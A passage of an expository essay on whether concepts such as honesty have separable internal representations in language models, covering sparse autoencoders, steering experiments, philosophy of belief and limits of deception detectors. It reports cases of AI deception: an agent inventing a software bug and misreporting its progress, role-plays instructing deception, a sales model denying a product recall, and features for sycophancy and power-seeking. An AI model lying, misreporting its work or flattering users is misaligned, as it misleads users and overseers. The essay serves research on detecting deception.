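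The theorem answers the worry that there isn't room for a separate feature for every concept, but it doesn't show that training produces such an arrangement or that honesty is among the features stored. As in the two-dimensional example, each feature's direction has to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' probes, but it can be close to those features' directions. So a vector for making a model more honest and one for making it more helpful could point in similar directions and still belong to separable features.

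### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers who use pairs of words or labelled examples find only the concepts they thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without labels. It is a small network that takes in an activation $x$ from the language model and learns to rebuild it from a few directions in a long list.

Its encoder gives every feature $i$ a vector $e_i$ and a threshold $t_i$, and computes

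$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\ e_i\cdot x+t_i).$$

After training, most of these numbers are zero for any one activation. The few that aren't form the sparse code. The decoder then multiplies each number by that feature's direction $d_i$ and adds up the results, together with a constant vector $d_0$:

$$\hat x=d_0+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Training adjusts all the vectors and thresholds to minimise the average of

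$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+c\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the activation. The second penalises activity so that the autoencoder uses few features, and $c$ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the numbers tiny and the directions very long.

We can build a toy version by hand for $x=2a+b=(2.6,\ 0.8)$. Let the encoder vectors be $(1,-0.75)$ and $(0,1.25)$, set the thresholds and the constant vector to zero, and use $a$ and $b$ as the decoder's directions. The code is then 2 and 1, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ exactly. We measure each concept with its encoder vector and change it along its decoder direction, and the design allows these two vectors to differ.

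However, the penalty has the drawback of favouring a merged feature if A and B often occur together in these proportions. The code above uses $2+1=3$ units of activity, while a single feature pointing along $x$ would rebuild it just as well with only 2.72, the length of $x$. An autoencoder trained on a model whose answers are usually both honest and helpful might therefore learn "honest and helpful" as one feature, even if the model represents the two separately.

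### The features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Until 2024, researchers had mostly tried this on small models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the network. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

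They checked their interpretations in two ways. To test whether a concept was present when its feature was active, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 examples per feature matched the interpretation, on a scale from 0 to 3. For the four features tested this way, strong activations nearly always matched the interpretation, and weak ones matched it less well. To test whether a feature affected behaviour, they held the feature at an artificially high or low value while the model ran. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

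A feature for errors in code shows more clearly how abstract these features can be. It responded to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but ignored the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. When Templeton and colleagues raised its activation on a correct program, the model predicted an error message. When they lowered it on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have produced without the fault. These results are hard to explain if the feature only detects certain strings of characters.

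They also found features for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), power-seeking and bias, and reported that manipulating these features changed the model's outputs. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. For example, a feature that was active whenever a text mentioned a swindler would not show that the model itself was dishonest.

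The steering results are also weaker evidence for separable features than they may seem. Getting a related effect by holding a feature at several times its maximum activation shows that later layers respond to that direction, but not that unrelated behaviour stays the same. The model that described itself as a bridge had clearly changed in more than one respect.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way of evaluating whether their features faithfully capture what the model computes. They also had trouble measuring how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present. Their set of features is also incomplete, and rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. Sonnet could list every London borough, but even the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. They estimate that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require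 an autoencoder with around a billion working features. Their largest had about 12 million.

### Representations of words the model could say

Two years later, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found directions in newer Claude models by a method that needs neither labels nor an autoencoder. Their "Jacobian lens" measures how a small change to an activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ affects the final activations at the same position and later ones, and averages this over a thousand prompts:

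$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's word vectors gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider" measures how strongly an activation disposes the model to output "spider", now or later.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest alone, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time. Replacing "France" with "China" in the activation changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent,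 so different parts of the network evidently used the same direction. Across 16 similar questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly active along its direction.

This is stronger evidence for separable features than the bridge experiment, because it swaps one concept for another and checks several specific consequences. But the directions seem to affect only one of the ways the model uses a concept. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. However, it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Testing only the model's answers about the language would therefore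 have wrongly suggested that the intervention had replaced the concept entirely.

In the most relevant experiment on honesty, Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then tested the model without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. On a scale from 0 (admitting the invention) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised it to 0.22. In a second test, with 100 role-plays that contained a hidden instruction to deceive, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and ablating 63 directions raised it to 0.23.

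So the improvement in honesty depended largely on directions that researchers can list and remove, as the view predicts. But there were 176 of them, and the list included words such as "reflection" and "constitution" as well as "honestly". The same ablation left the original model's score on the first test at 0.25, so any honesty it showed there must have come from something else.

The lens could also give similar readings when a model is lying and when it has caught someone else lying. The word "fake" appeared both when Claude Opus 4.6 decided to invent a bug and when Claude Opus 4.5 recognised that some search results were fabricated. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens yields a "bag of concepts", which shows which concepts are active but not how they are related. It also covers only concepts that a single token can name, and they don't claim that it would reveal all strategic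 or misaligned thinking.

### What the view predicts

If honesty is a separable feature, some probe should detect it on new kinds of input. Probes trained separately on examples of the model lying about products, hiding programming errors and playing dishonest characters should also be roughly the same. One probe's failure on new input is only weak evidence against the view, but the view would be hard to defend if every probe failed, however varied its training examples.

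This view also predicts that adding the right vector will change honesty without affecting anything that can vary independently of it. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes this as an ideal in which steering can be "lossless and safe". Superposition makes the prediction less strict, because nearly orthogonal directions interfere slightly and strong steering magnifies the interference. Some side effects are not evidence against the view. For example, if no dishonest answer could help the customer with the recalled heater, making the model honest may well make it more helpful too, even if the two features are completely separate.

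Park and colleagues define a concept's direction uniquely, except for its length, so different methods should find the same one. It is less clear which features different autoencoders should have in common. Templeton and colleagues' smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. These might be one concept at different levels of detail, but anyone who claims this has to explain which level contains the unit that the network uses. Autoencoders of the same size can also learn different features.

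The claim that many concepts have directions of their own has good support for places, languages, grammatical forms and errors in code. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that all concepts do, because the relation between a thing and its parts had no direction in LLaMA-2, and the autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in Sonnet's activations unexplained. Better methods might close those gaps, but nobody has shown that they would.

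On the modest version of this view, a model may have no feature for honesty even if it has features for everything honesty depends on, so the claim that it has one needs its own evidence. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model could represent New York City without a feature for it, by combining features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". Similarly, a model might have separate features for what it believes, what it is asserting and whom it is addressing, and be honest or dishonest depending on how these combine.

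## The view that concepts are aspects of behaviour

If a model's honesty depends on how its belief, its assertion and its audience combine, there may be no separate part of the model that is its honesty, and "honest" would describe an aspect of how it behaves. One argument for this view is that a network stores everything it learns in the same weights, so no part of it holds any single item. Another is that believing something, or being honest, is just being disposed to behave in certain ways, whatever the system is like inside. A third is that "deceptive" belongs to a different level of description from the network's computations, and a concept at one level need not correspond to a distinct part at the other.

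Any one of these arguments could fail while the others hold. Someone who thinks honesty is a disposition can accept that every fact has its own place in the weights. Even if a network stored its facts separately, it might still need all its parts working together to deceive people.

### Storing many beliefs in the same weights

Philosophers debated holistic storage decades before large language models existed. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, start from the ordinary assumption that beliefs are distinct states with a meaning, each of which can cause further beliefs and actions. They call this propositional modularity. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He needs many other beliefs about cars, keys and refrigerators to hold that one, but once he has them, he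 can gain or lose it alone.

Modularity also implies that there is usually a fact about which belief someone used. For example, the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have used his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both. We could ask the same question about the model that denied the heater's recall, since either the shop's instructions or the customer's hopes might have been enough to produce the answer.

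To show how a system could violate modularity, Ramsey and colleagues built a tiny network, Network A, that judges whether sentences are true. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight inputs encode the animal and eight encode what it supposedly has, so "Dogs have fur" becomes 11000011 00001111. A network of this kind typically computes

$$h_j=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{16}w_{ji}\,x_i+b_j\Big),\qquad y=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{4}v_j\,h_j+c\Big),$$

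where $x_i$ are the inputs, $h_j$ the hidden units and $y$ the output. Training sets the weights $w_{ji}$ and $v_j$ and the constants $b_j$ and $c$, called biases, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones until its output was above 0.9 for every truth and below 0.1 for every falsehood. It also gave the right answers for two sentences it had never seen, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

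Everything Network A has learned is stored in 73 numbers (68 weights and five biases). No input weight is specific to a single sentence, because the coding gives different sentences many of the same active inputs. "Dogs have legs" and "Fish have legs" share six of their eight active inputs, although one is true and the other false. The thirteenth input is active for ten of the sixteen sentences, so changing any of its four weights affects the calculation for all ten. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no part of the network represents any particular proposition, and that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of one proposition helped to cause an answer.

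They then trained Network B in the same way, with "Fish have eggs" as a seventeenth sentence. It differed from Network A throughout, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the new sentence. Networks trained on a few more or fewer sentences would differ just as much. All of them would store the information that dogs have fur, but they would share no feature that could be described in terms of their weights, so the stored belief would fail the uniqueness test.

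The comparison between Networks A and B is weaker evidence than it looks. Two networks trained on the same sentences usually differ throughout if they start from different random weights, so widespread differences don't show that the extra sentence is spread across the network. A better test would be to start from Network A and look for the smallest change that adds "Fish have eggs" without changing the other sixteen answers.

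Ramsey and colleagues conclude only that if networks like these turn out to be the best account of human memory, then beliefs do not exist, just as phlogiston (the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off) does not exist. Someone who thinks concepts are aspects of behaviour can accept their premise about storage without accepting this conclusion, because beliefs may exist even if they aren't separate items.

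### Can a belief be a cause without being a separate part?

In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich reports that the philosopher Andy Clark replied that we can say which belief caused an action without finding it in the network. We only need to ask what would have happened without it. Someone who sees a car crash and calls for help would not have called if they hadn't believed there was a crash, but they would have called whether or not they believed that cats have fur.

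Stich answers that this test fails when a second belief could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau in fact used his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the train belief did nothing. Researchers who use ablation face the same problem, since another representation may produce the same answer once they remove the one the model was using.

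The obvious way to repair Clark's test, keeping the hotel belief inactive while removing the train belief, requires disabling one belief without disturbing the other, which holistic storage is supposed to make impossible. So the test can identify causes in easy cases like the car crash, but it can't by itself defend the common-sense picture in cases like Clouseau's.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, questions an earlier step. She argues that a representation spread across many weights can still be a cause, even if no distinct part of the network represents the proposition. Ramsey and colleagues would need to show that distributed representations have no effects, and she points out that they don't try to. She adds that a state can be distinct in one science without being distinct in a more basic one. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which plays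 a definite role in genetics even if biochemistry has no special category for the structure that realises it.

The example is not ideal, because Vernon Ingram had traced the condition in the 1950s to a change in a single amino acid of haemoglobin, which makes the gene look rather like a separable part, but Egan's general point survives. She also cites a simple distributed network, by Forster and Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it isn't stored in a separate place. This is direct evidence that one item can be changed alone under distributed storage, at least in a small network.

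Stich himself later doubted the step from "nothing in the network fits our idea of belief" to "there are no beliefs". People might instead say that beliefs exist but common sense was wrong about them, as astronomers before Copernicus were wrong about planets. Stich came to think that no correct theory of reference exists to decide between these descriptions. Similarly, if a network had no separate part for honesty, that would not by itself show that the model could not be honest.

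### From weights to activations

The argument about storage concerns weights, but most researchers who look for honesty in networks examine activations. Ramsey and colleagues considered whether a belief might be a pattern of activation. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values define a point in a four-dimensional space, and every other sentence has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues reject the proposal because beliefs last. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence, and a network has only one pattern at a time.

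They also reject the idea that a lasting belief is a disposition to produce such a pattern. The same weights are responsible for all these dispositions, so one can't say that the disposition for the train sentence was active while the one for the hotel sentence was idle.

These replies are reasonable as answers about what a lasting belief is, but they don't show that passing states are inseparable too. One activation can be the sum of many directions, so a single pattern can represent several things at once. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in Claude's activations and showed that a particular representation had helped to cause a particular answer. Ramsey and colleagues had said that it made no sense to ask whether a particular representation did this in Network A.

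Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from lasting ones, which it would encode in its weights. Honesty can be either, since a particular lie occurs during one answer while an honest character persists between conversations. If the weights store attitudes holistically, that would be a reason to doubt that anyone can find or edit the honest character separately from the network's other attitudes. It would be a much weaker reason to doubt that a particular lie has a recognisable signature in the activations.

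Ramsey and colleagues also considered the objection that networks might have a hidden code that keeps their beliefs distinct. A word processor, for example, may scatter a sentence across many memory addresses, so that nobody could find it by looking at the memory, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence alone. They conceded that discovering such a code in networks would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to show that one was likely to exist. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for such a code. So far they have mostly found directions for concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, whereas Ramsey and colleagues were writing about whole propositions.

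### Belief as a pattern in what a system does

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that to believe the ice is thin is, roughly, to be prone to skate warily, warn other skaters and agree with people who say it is thin. On his view, the belief is not a separate event that causes the wary skating. This dispositional argument doesn't depend on how networks store information.

Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well enough. He once heard a programmer complain that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful for an opponent to know, although nothing in the program's code stated such a rule. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means fitting a stereotype of how people with that belief act, think and feel. When someone fits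 the stereotype only partly, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether they have the belief.

Suppose the sales model denies the recall when the shop tells it to protect sales, admits it when the customer mentions a child, and usually avoids the subject. If we extend Schwitzgebel's account from belief to honesty, the model is honest to some extent, and no measurement of its activations could show that it was really honest or dishonest.

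Dispositionalists can still use internal evidence. Chalmers compares two accounts of how to work out from scratch what someone believes. Donald Davidson's interpreter may use only facts about the person's behaviour, while David Lewis's may use every physical fact about the person. Lewis's version was never practical for people, but researchers can record every weight and activation of a neural network. A strict dispositionalist would welcome these records because they could help predict what the model would do in untested situations.

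Representationalists think that having a belief requires an internal state with the right content. On Jerry Fodor's account, as Egan summarises it, people who believe that Clinton is a Democrat stand in a certain computational relation to an inner sentence with that meaning. Representationalists can point to Clouseau, whose general dispositions may be the same whichever belief he used, and to a machine that Ned Block imagined, which holds sensible conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The machine is disposed to speak as an intelligent person would, but few people would call it intelligent.

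Dispositions need causes, as defenders of separable features might point out, but the cause need not be a separate part. A sugar cube dissolves in water because of its molecular structure, and no separate piece of the cube is its solubility.

Representationalists have to rely on dispositions too. As Chalmers points out, someone who believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$, and nobody can store infinitely many sentences. Fodor therefore required inner sentences only for beliefs that take part in an actual mental process, and treated the rest as dispositions. Egan objects that nobody has explained how a dispositional belief could come to take part in such a process. Still, the disagreement is narrower than it seems. When the model lies about the heater, a representationalist would expect it to represent the recall at that moment, and a dispositionalist can allow this without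 making it a condition of lying.

### Do ascribed beliefs predict what language models do?

Whether belief is a useful description of a language model's behaviour is partly an empirical question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied this question in nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The models had to judge whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each domain. Three were about how likely the event was, and 13 required a decision that should depend on that likelihood.

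Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A model might have to act if the probability was above 20%, or decide whether to accept a bet that gained four points if the event occurred and lost one if it didn't, or treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. An agent that maximises its expected score should act in all three cases if it thinks the probability is 25%. It should decline if the bet gains only two points and still risks one, because the expected gain is then $0.25\times2-0.75=-0.25$.

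Smolin and Wilder then asked whether one number per case, $z$, could account for all of a model's answers. They interpreted $z$ as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they assumed

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid z)}{1-P(\text{yes}\mid z)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0,$$

with the same $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ for every case in a domain. A higher degree of belief must therefore always make "yes" more likely. Without some such restriction the test would be empty, because a single real number can encode any behaviour at all if the rules for decoding it are flexible enough.

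They estimated $z$ for new cases from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. For the strongest models, a rule fitted to two domains also predicted decisions in the third. A single probability given by such a model had over 90% of the predictive power of all its other answers combined. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

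This is good evidence that capable models behave as if they had degrees of belief, at least about simple questions with two possible answers. It also supports tests of honesty such as MASK, which assume that models have beliefs that can be elicited. Dennett would presumably need little more evidence to say that the models have beliefs.

The result doesn't favour dispositions over internal representations, though. A network that computed a probability at one layer and used it in every later decision would give answers that fit together in the same way. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether beliefs require a particular kind of internal state, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. The experiment also gave the models no particular reason to lie, so although it shows how coherent their beliefs are, it doesn't show how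 honest the models are.

An experiment by Smolin and Wilder complicates the idea that a disposition belongs to a model as such. They had two models reason about a case several times, and after each piece of reasoning they asked repeatedly for a probability. Roughly half of the variation in the answers about a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had been given. The same weights can therefore support different beliefs in different conversations, so someone who calls a model honest has to specify whether they mean the weights or the model in one conversation.

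### Deception and the algorithm behind it

Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, argue that researchers lack an account of how intentional and algorithmic descriptions of a system relate to each other. Intentional descriptions attribute beliefs, desires and plans to the system. Algorithmic descriptions, which interpretability mostly provides, explain how it carries out a task. Strategic deception is an intentional notion, because a strategic deceiver acts on beliefs about the consequences of its actions and about what other agents think. A model trained always to say that the sky is green isn't deceptive in this sense, because its answer doesn't depend on such beliefs. Angelou and Smith's argument doesn't require deception to be only a disposition.

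In the simplest case, one variable in the algorithm corresponds to one intentional state. Angelou and Smith give the example of the direction that makes a model refuse a request. It lets researchers replace "the model has decided to refuse" with a measurement. But deception might consist of simpler states, which consist of still simpler ones, and only the simplest might have variables of their own. The network might also represent the same thing in several overlapping ways, depending on how someone phrases the question.

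In the hardest case, nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the state. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules, and some patterns, called gliders, travel across it. Gliders are stable and predictable, but they appear in none of the rules. Angelou and Smith suggest that a network may similarly represent some things only tacitly. Their other example is a chess program that chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. We can see which move it chose, but the reason lies in the search as a whole rather than in any single variable.

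The chess example comes from an earlier argument against the strong feature hypothesis, the claim that everything a network computes with is a direction and that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. If this were true, a complete list of features would completely describe the network. The evidence so far supports only the weaker claim that many concepts have directions. Finding millions more would not establish the strong claim, because researchers search for directions that people can interpret.

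Another objection is that features can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a feature for deception becomes active just before the model denies the recall. Earlier computation must have derived from the shop's instructions that deceiving the customer would protect sales, and later computation must turn the active feature into the word "no". If each of these steps needed its own feature to explain it, the explanation would never end, so at some point the network must do things without first representing that it is going to do them. A network may also use quantities that mean nothing outside its own calculation, such as a count of the steps left, and people who interpret features by looking at the texts that activate them would probably miss these.

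Angelou and Smith also ask whether looking for the part that corresponds to deception might be what Ryle called a category mistake. Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. The university is the way these things are organised, not another building.

A commenter on Angelou and Smith's essay argues that some intentional states, including refusal, clearly do have useful representations, and that researchers can make progress on those without a general theory. One of the authors replies that simple correspondences may exist for some states, and objects only to the assumption that they must exist for every state of interest. The commenter also suggests that "the model believes that Paris is the capital of France" may correspond to something simple. If so, a detector could compare what the model believes with what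 it says and catch every intentional lie, including strategic ones.

The author doubts that the detector would extend from facts about capitals to a belief such as "this safeguard is adequate", which the model may have to work out on the spot. The detector would also miss a model that says whatever people want to hear without representing whether what it says is true.

The commenter is right that a detector can be built before there is a complete theory. It can also work by finding a sign of deception rather than deception itself, just as a visitor could infer from the lecture halls that a town has a university. But lecture halls are a reliable sign only where universities have them, and a detector based on one sign of deception would similarly depend on future deceptions resembling past ones.

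The success with refusal is also limited evidence about deception. A model can often decide whether to refuse before it writes the first word, and developers train it specifically on that decision. Deception instead depends on how a model's assertions relate to its beliefs and to its audience, and these relationships may change several times in one conversation.

Angelou and Smith propose studying the abilities that deception requires, such as modelling the world, oneself and the user, pursuing long-term goals and concealing one's reasoning. Even if each ability had its own representation, deception could still be an aspect of how they work together. Researchers could then monitor the representations of these abilities, but would have no single representation of deception to remove.

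### From concepts to propositions

Chalmers argues that even a perfect list of active concepts would not show which proposition a model is representing. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition would still leave the model's attitude towards it unclear. A model that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened, want one to happen, or merely be supposing it. He therefore recommends looking for propositional attitudes, which combine a proposition with an attitude such as belief, desire or supposition.

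The concepts "heater", "recall" and "safe" could all be active whether the model is about to reveal the recall or conceal it. To recognise a lie, researchers would have to find that the model represents one proposition as true while asserting a conflicting one. The "bag of concepts" that Gurnee and colleagues obtained from Claude doesn't contain that information.

Chalmers leaves open the possibility of reading propositions from a network. He describes work by Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained one probe to recognise names, another to recognise countries, and used a third to find which name the network had bound to which country. Together, the probes let them read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Their method covers only a few kinds of proposition chosen in advance, but it shows that separable concepts can be combined into something with the structure of a belief. Chalmers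 hopes that researchers will eventually be able to keep a running log of a system's most important attitudes, and he expects this to take decades.

So his argument counts against treating a feature for a concept as a belief or a goal, but not against separability, because an attitude might have a separable representation made of several parts.

### Do features refute holism about meaning?

Representations might also be inseparable because each gets its meaning from all the others. Philosophers call this view holism about meaning, and Grindrod (2026) considers it in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. Language models represent words as points in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. On the account he defends, a word's closeness to other words captures its meaning, and its absolute position is irrelevant. Two models with quite different spaces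 can therefore represent a word the same way if it has the same nearest neighbours in both.

Autoencoder features suggest a rival account, in which meanings are built from a set of smaller ones. "King" might combine features for being male, royal and a leader, and it would be close to "queen" because they share some of these features. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove "ferocious" from "lion" and add "cuddly".

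Grindrod replies that being able to rebuild an activation from features doesn't make those features parts of its meaning. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips would be interchangeable, and words could be rebuilt from them, but no one could learn from the strips what the words mean. He acknowledges one important difference, which is that people can interpret many autoencoder features.

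He then looks at the four noticeable features that one small autoencoder gave for the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. The strongest responded to forms of the word "grow", and the others to words ending in "-ing", words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and verbs about the body. These features describe the word's role in the sentence quite well, but they hardly break its meaning into simpler ones, since most of the meaning of "growing" is in the feature for "grow". Large autoencoders are even less likely to find a basic stock of meanings, because they can have many more features than the language has words.

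Any theory that builds meanings from parts also faces an old problem, which Grindrod takes from Fodor. If the meaning of "red" contains the meaning "coloured", we should be able to remove that part and keep the rest. But the rest would still have to pick out red things, all of which are coloured, so the removed part seems to have added nothing. This resembles the case of the triangle's equal sides and equal angles. Features add a new difficulty because they come in degrees, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a king to be half as royal.

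Grindrod concludes that holism is compatible with the discovery of features, provided that the features are countable. This condition may be hard to meet if countability requires a fact about where one feature ends and the next begins, because Templeton and colleagues' three autoencoders produced different numbers of features for San Francisco.

Holism about meaning doesn't rule out finding or moving a single representation. The king in a chess set is a separate piece of wood that anyone can pick up, although it is a king only because of the rules and the other pieces. Similarly, a direction in a network may get its meaning from the rest of the network and still be something researchers can isolate. But further training could then change what the direction means without changing the direction itself, and a probe that once measured honesty would continue to give readings, but of something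 else.

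## The view that separability depends on method, place and data

If further training can change what a direction means, then "this direction represents honesty" may be true of one version of a network and false of the next. On the third view, most claims about separability are incomplete because they don't specify everything that separability is relative to: a model, a layer, a set of inputs and a decision about which descriptions of the activations count as equivalent.

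### What a claim has to specify

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) propose stating the hypothesis for one feature at a time, to avoid problems with two broader versions. The claim that networks represent every feature as a direction has known counterexamples. The claim that they represent some features this way can't be refuted, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample wasn't one of the features they meant.

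To do this, one chooses a model, a layer, a collection of inputs $\mathcal{D}$, a rule $y(x)$ that gives the correct label for each input, a measure of error $\ell$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, the layer linearly represents the feature when some matrix $W$ and vector $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(Wh(x)+b,\ y(x))\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

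To support the separate claim that the model uses the feature, researchers need to intervene on the activation and find that the output changes as it would if the feature itself changed.

A network trained on games of Othello shows how much the choice of label can matter. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Probes for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move were right 99% of the time at the fourth layer. Either label can be worked out from the other if you know whose turn it is, but the relation between them reverses with every move, and a linear probe can't adjust for that. The choice of inputs matters too, because the two labels coincide on positions with Black to move. A researcher who used only those positions would have found that linear probes worked for colour as well.

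Lee and colleagues collect similar cases in which the result depended on the test, the layer or the relation studied. An older set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies ("man is to woman as king is to what?") in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. In work on traits such as truthfulness and refusal, probing and steering worked best at the 15th of a model's 28 layers. Two language models represented the relation between countries and their capitals linearly, but not the relation between companies and their chief executives, perhaps because the latter pairs appear together less often in the training text.

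This definition makes disagreements easier to settle, but it is weaker than the three tests. It requires only that some $W$ works, so a concept can satisfy it and still fail the uniqueness test. It also does not require the intervention to leave unrelated behaviour alone. A researcher can make a feature "linear" by raising the tolerance $\varepsilon$, so researchers have to fix it before anyone sees the results.

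### Which descriptions count as the same

The numbers in an activation depend on a choice of coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues that a claim about representations is incomplete until it says which changes of coordinates merely redescribe the same representation. Mathematicians call a suitable collection of such changes a group.

The earlier example in two dimensions, with $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0.6,0.8)$ and $x=2a+b=(2.6,0.8)$, shows what depends on this. Suppose we rewrite every activation by the rule

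$$(x_1,x_2)\mapsto(x_1-0.75x_2,\ 1.25x_2).$$

Then $a$ stays at $(1,0)$, $b$ becomes $(0,1)$, and $x$ becomes $(2,1)$. If we adjust the weights that read the activation to compensate, the network gives the same answers as before, but $a$ and $b$ are now orthogonal. The probe $p$ has to change in the opposite way to keep its readings the same, so it also becomes $(1,0)$. The direction for reading A is now the same as the direction for changing it. Ablating $a$, which used to remove too much A, now removes exactly the right amount.

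Some facts stay the same when the coordinates change. The activation still contains two units of A and one of B, and subtracting $(p\cdot x)\,a$ still removes A without changing B. Of the earlier operations, only this subtraction worked in the old coordinates, and it works in every coordinate system.

The paper compares three groups, each of which includes the one before.

| Changes that count as mere redescription | What they preserve | A claim that survives them |
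|---|---|---|
| shifts, rotations and reflections | lengths and angles | a steering vector of length 4 changes the answer |
| the same, plus uniform rescaling | angles | two concepts have nearly orthogonal directions |
| shifts and any invertible linear map | straight lines and the dimension of subspaces | both directions lie in this plane |

The more changes of coordinates a claim holds under, the more it describes the representation rather than the coordinates. The model's design also partly determines which group of changes to consider. The part of a model that relates one token to others takes the dot products of two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. As with Park and colleagues' word vectors and activations, we can undo any invertible transformation of one set by transforming the other, at least in the standard design. The angle between two keys can therefore change without changing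 what the model computes, although researchers have used such angles to explain what models do.

A well-known result about refusal shows how an argument can switch unnoticed between two different objects. Researchers took the mean difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. They steered with this vector, which depends on its length, and ablated it, which depends only on the line it lies on. Both interventions worked, and the researchers reported them as evidence for a single refusal direction. The paper doesn't dispute either result, but it objects that an arrow and a line are different objects, so evidence about one isn't automatically evidence about the other.

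### Days of the week on a circle

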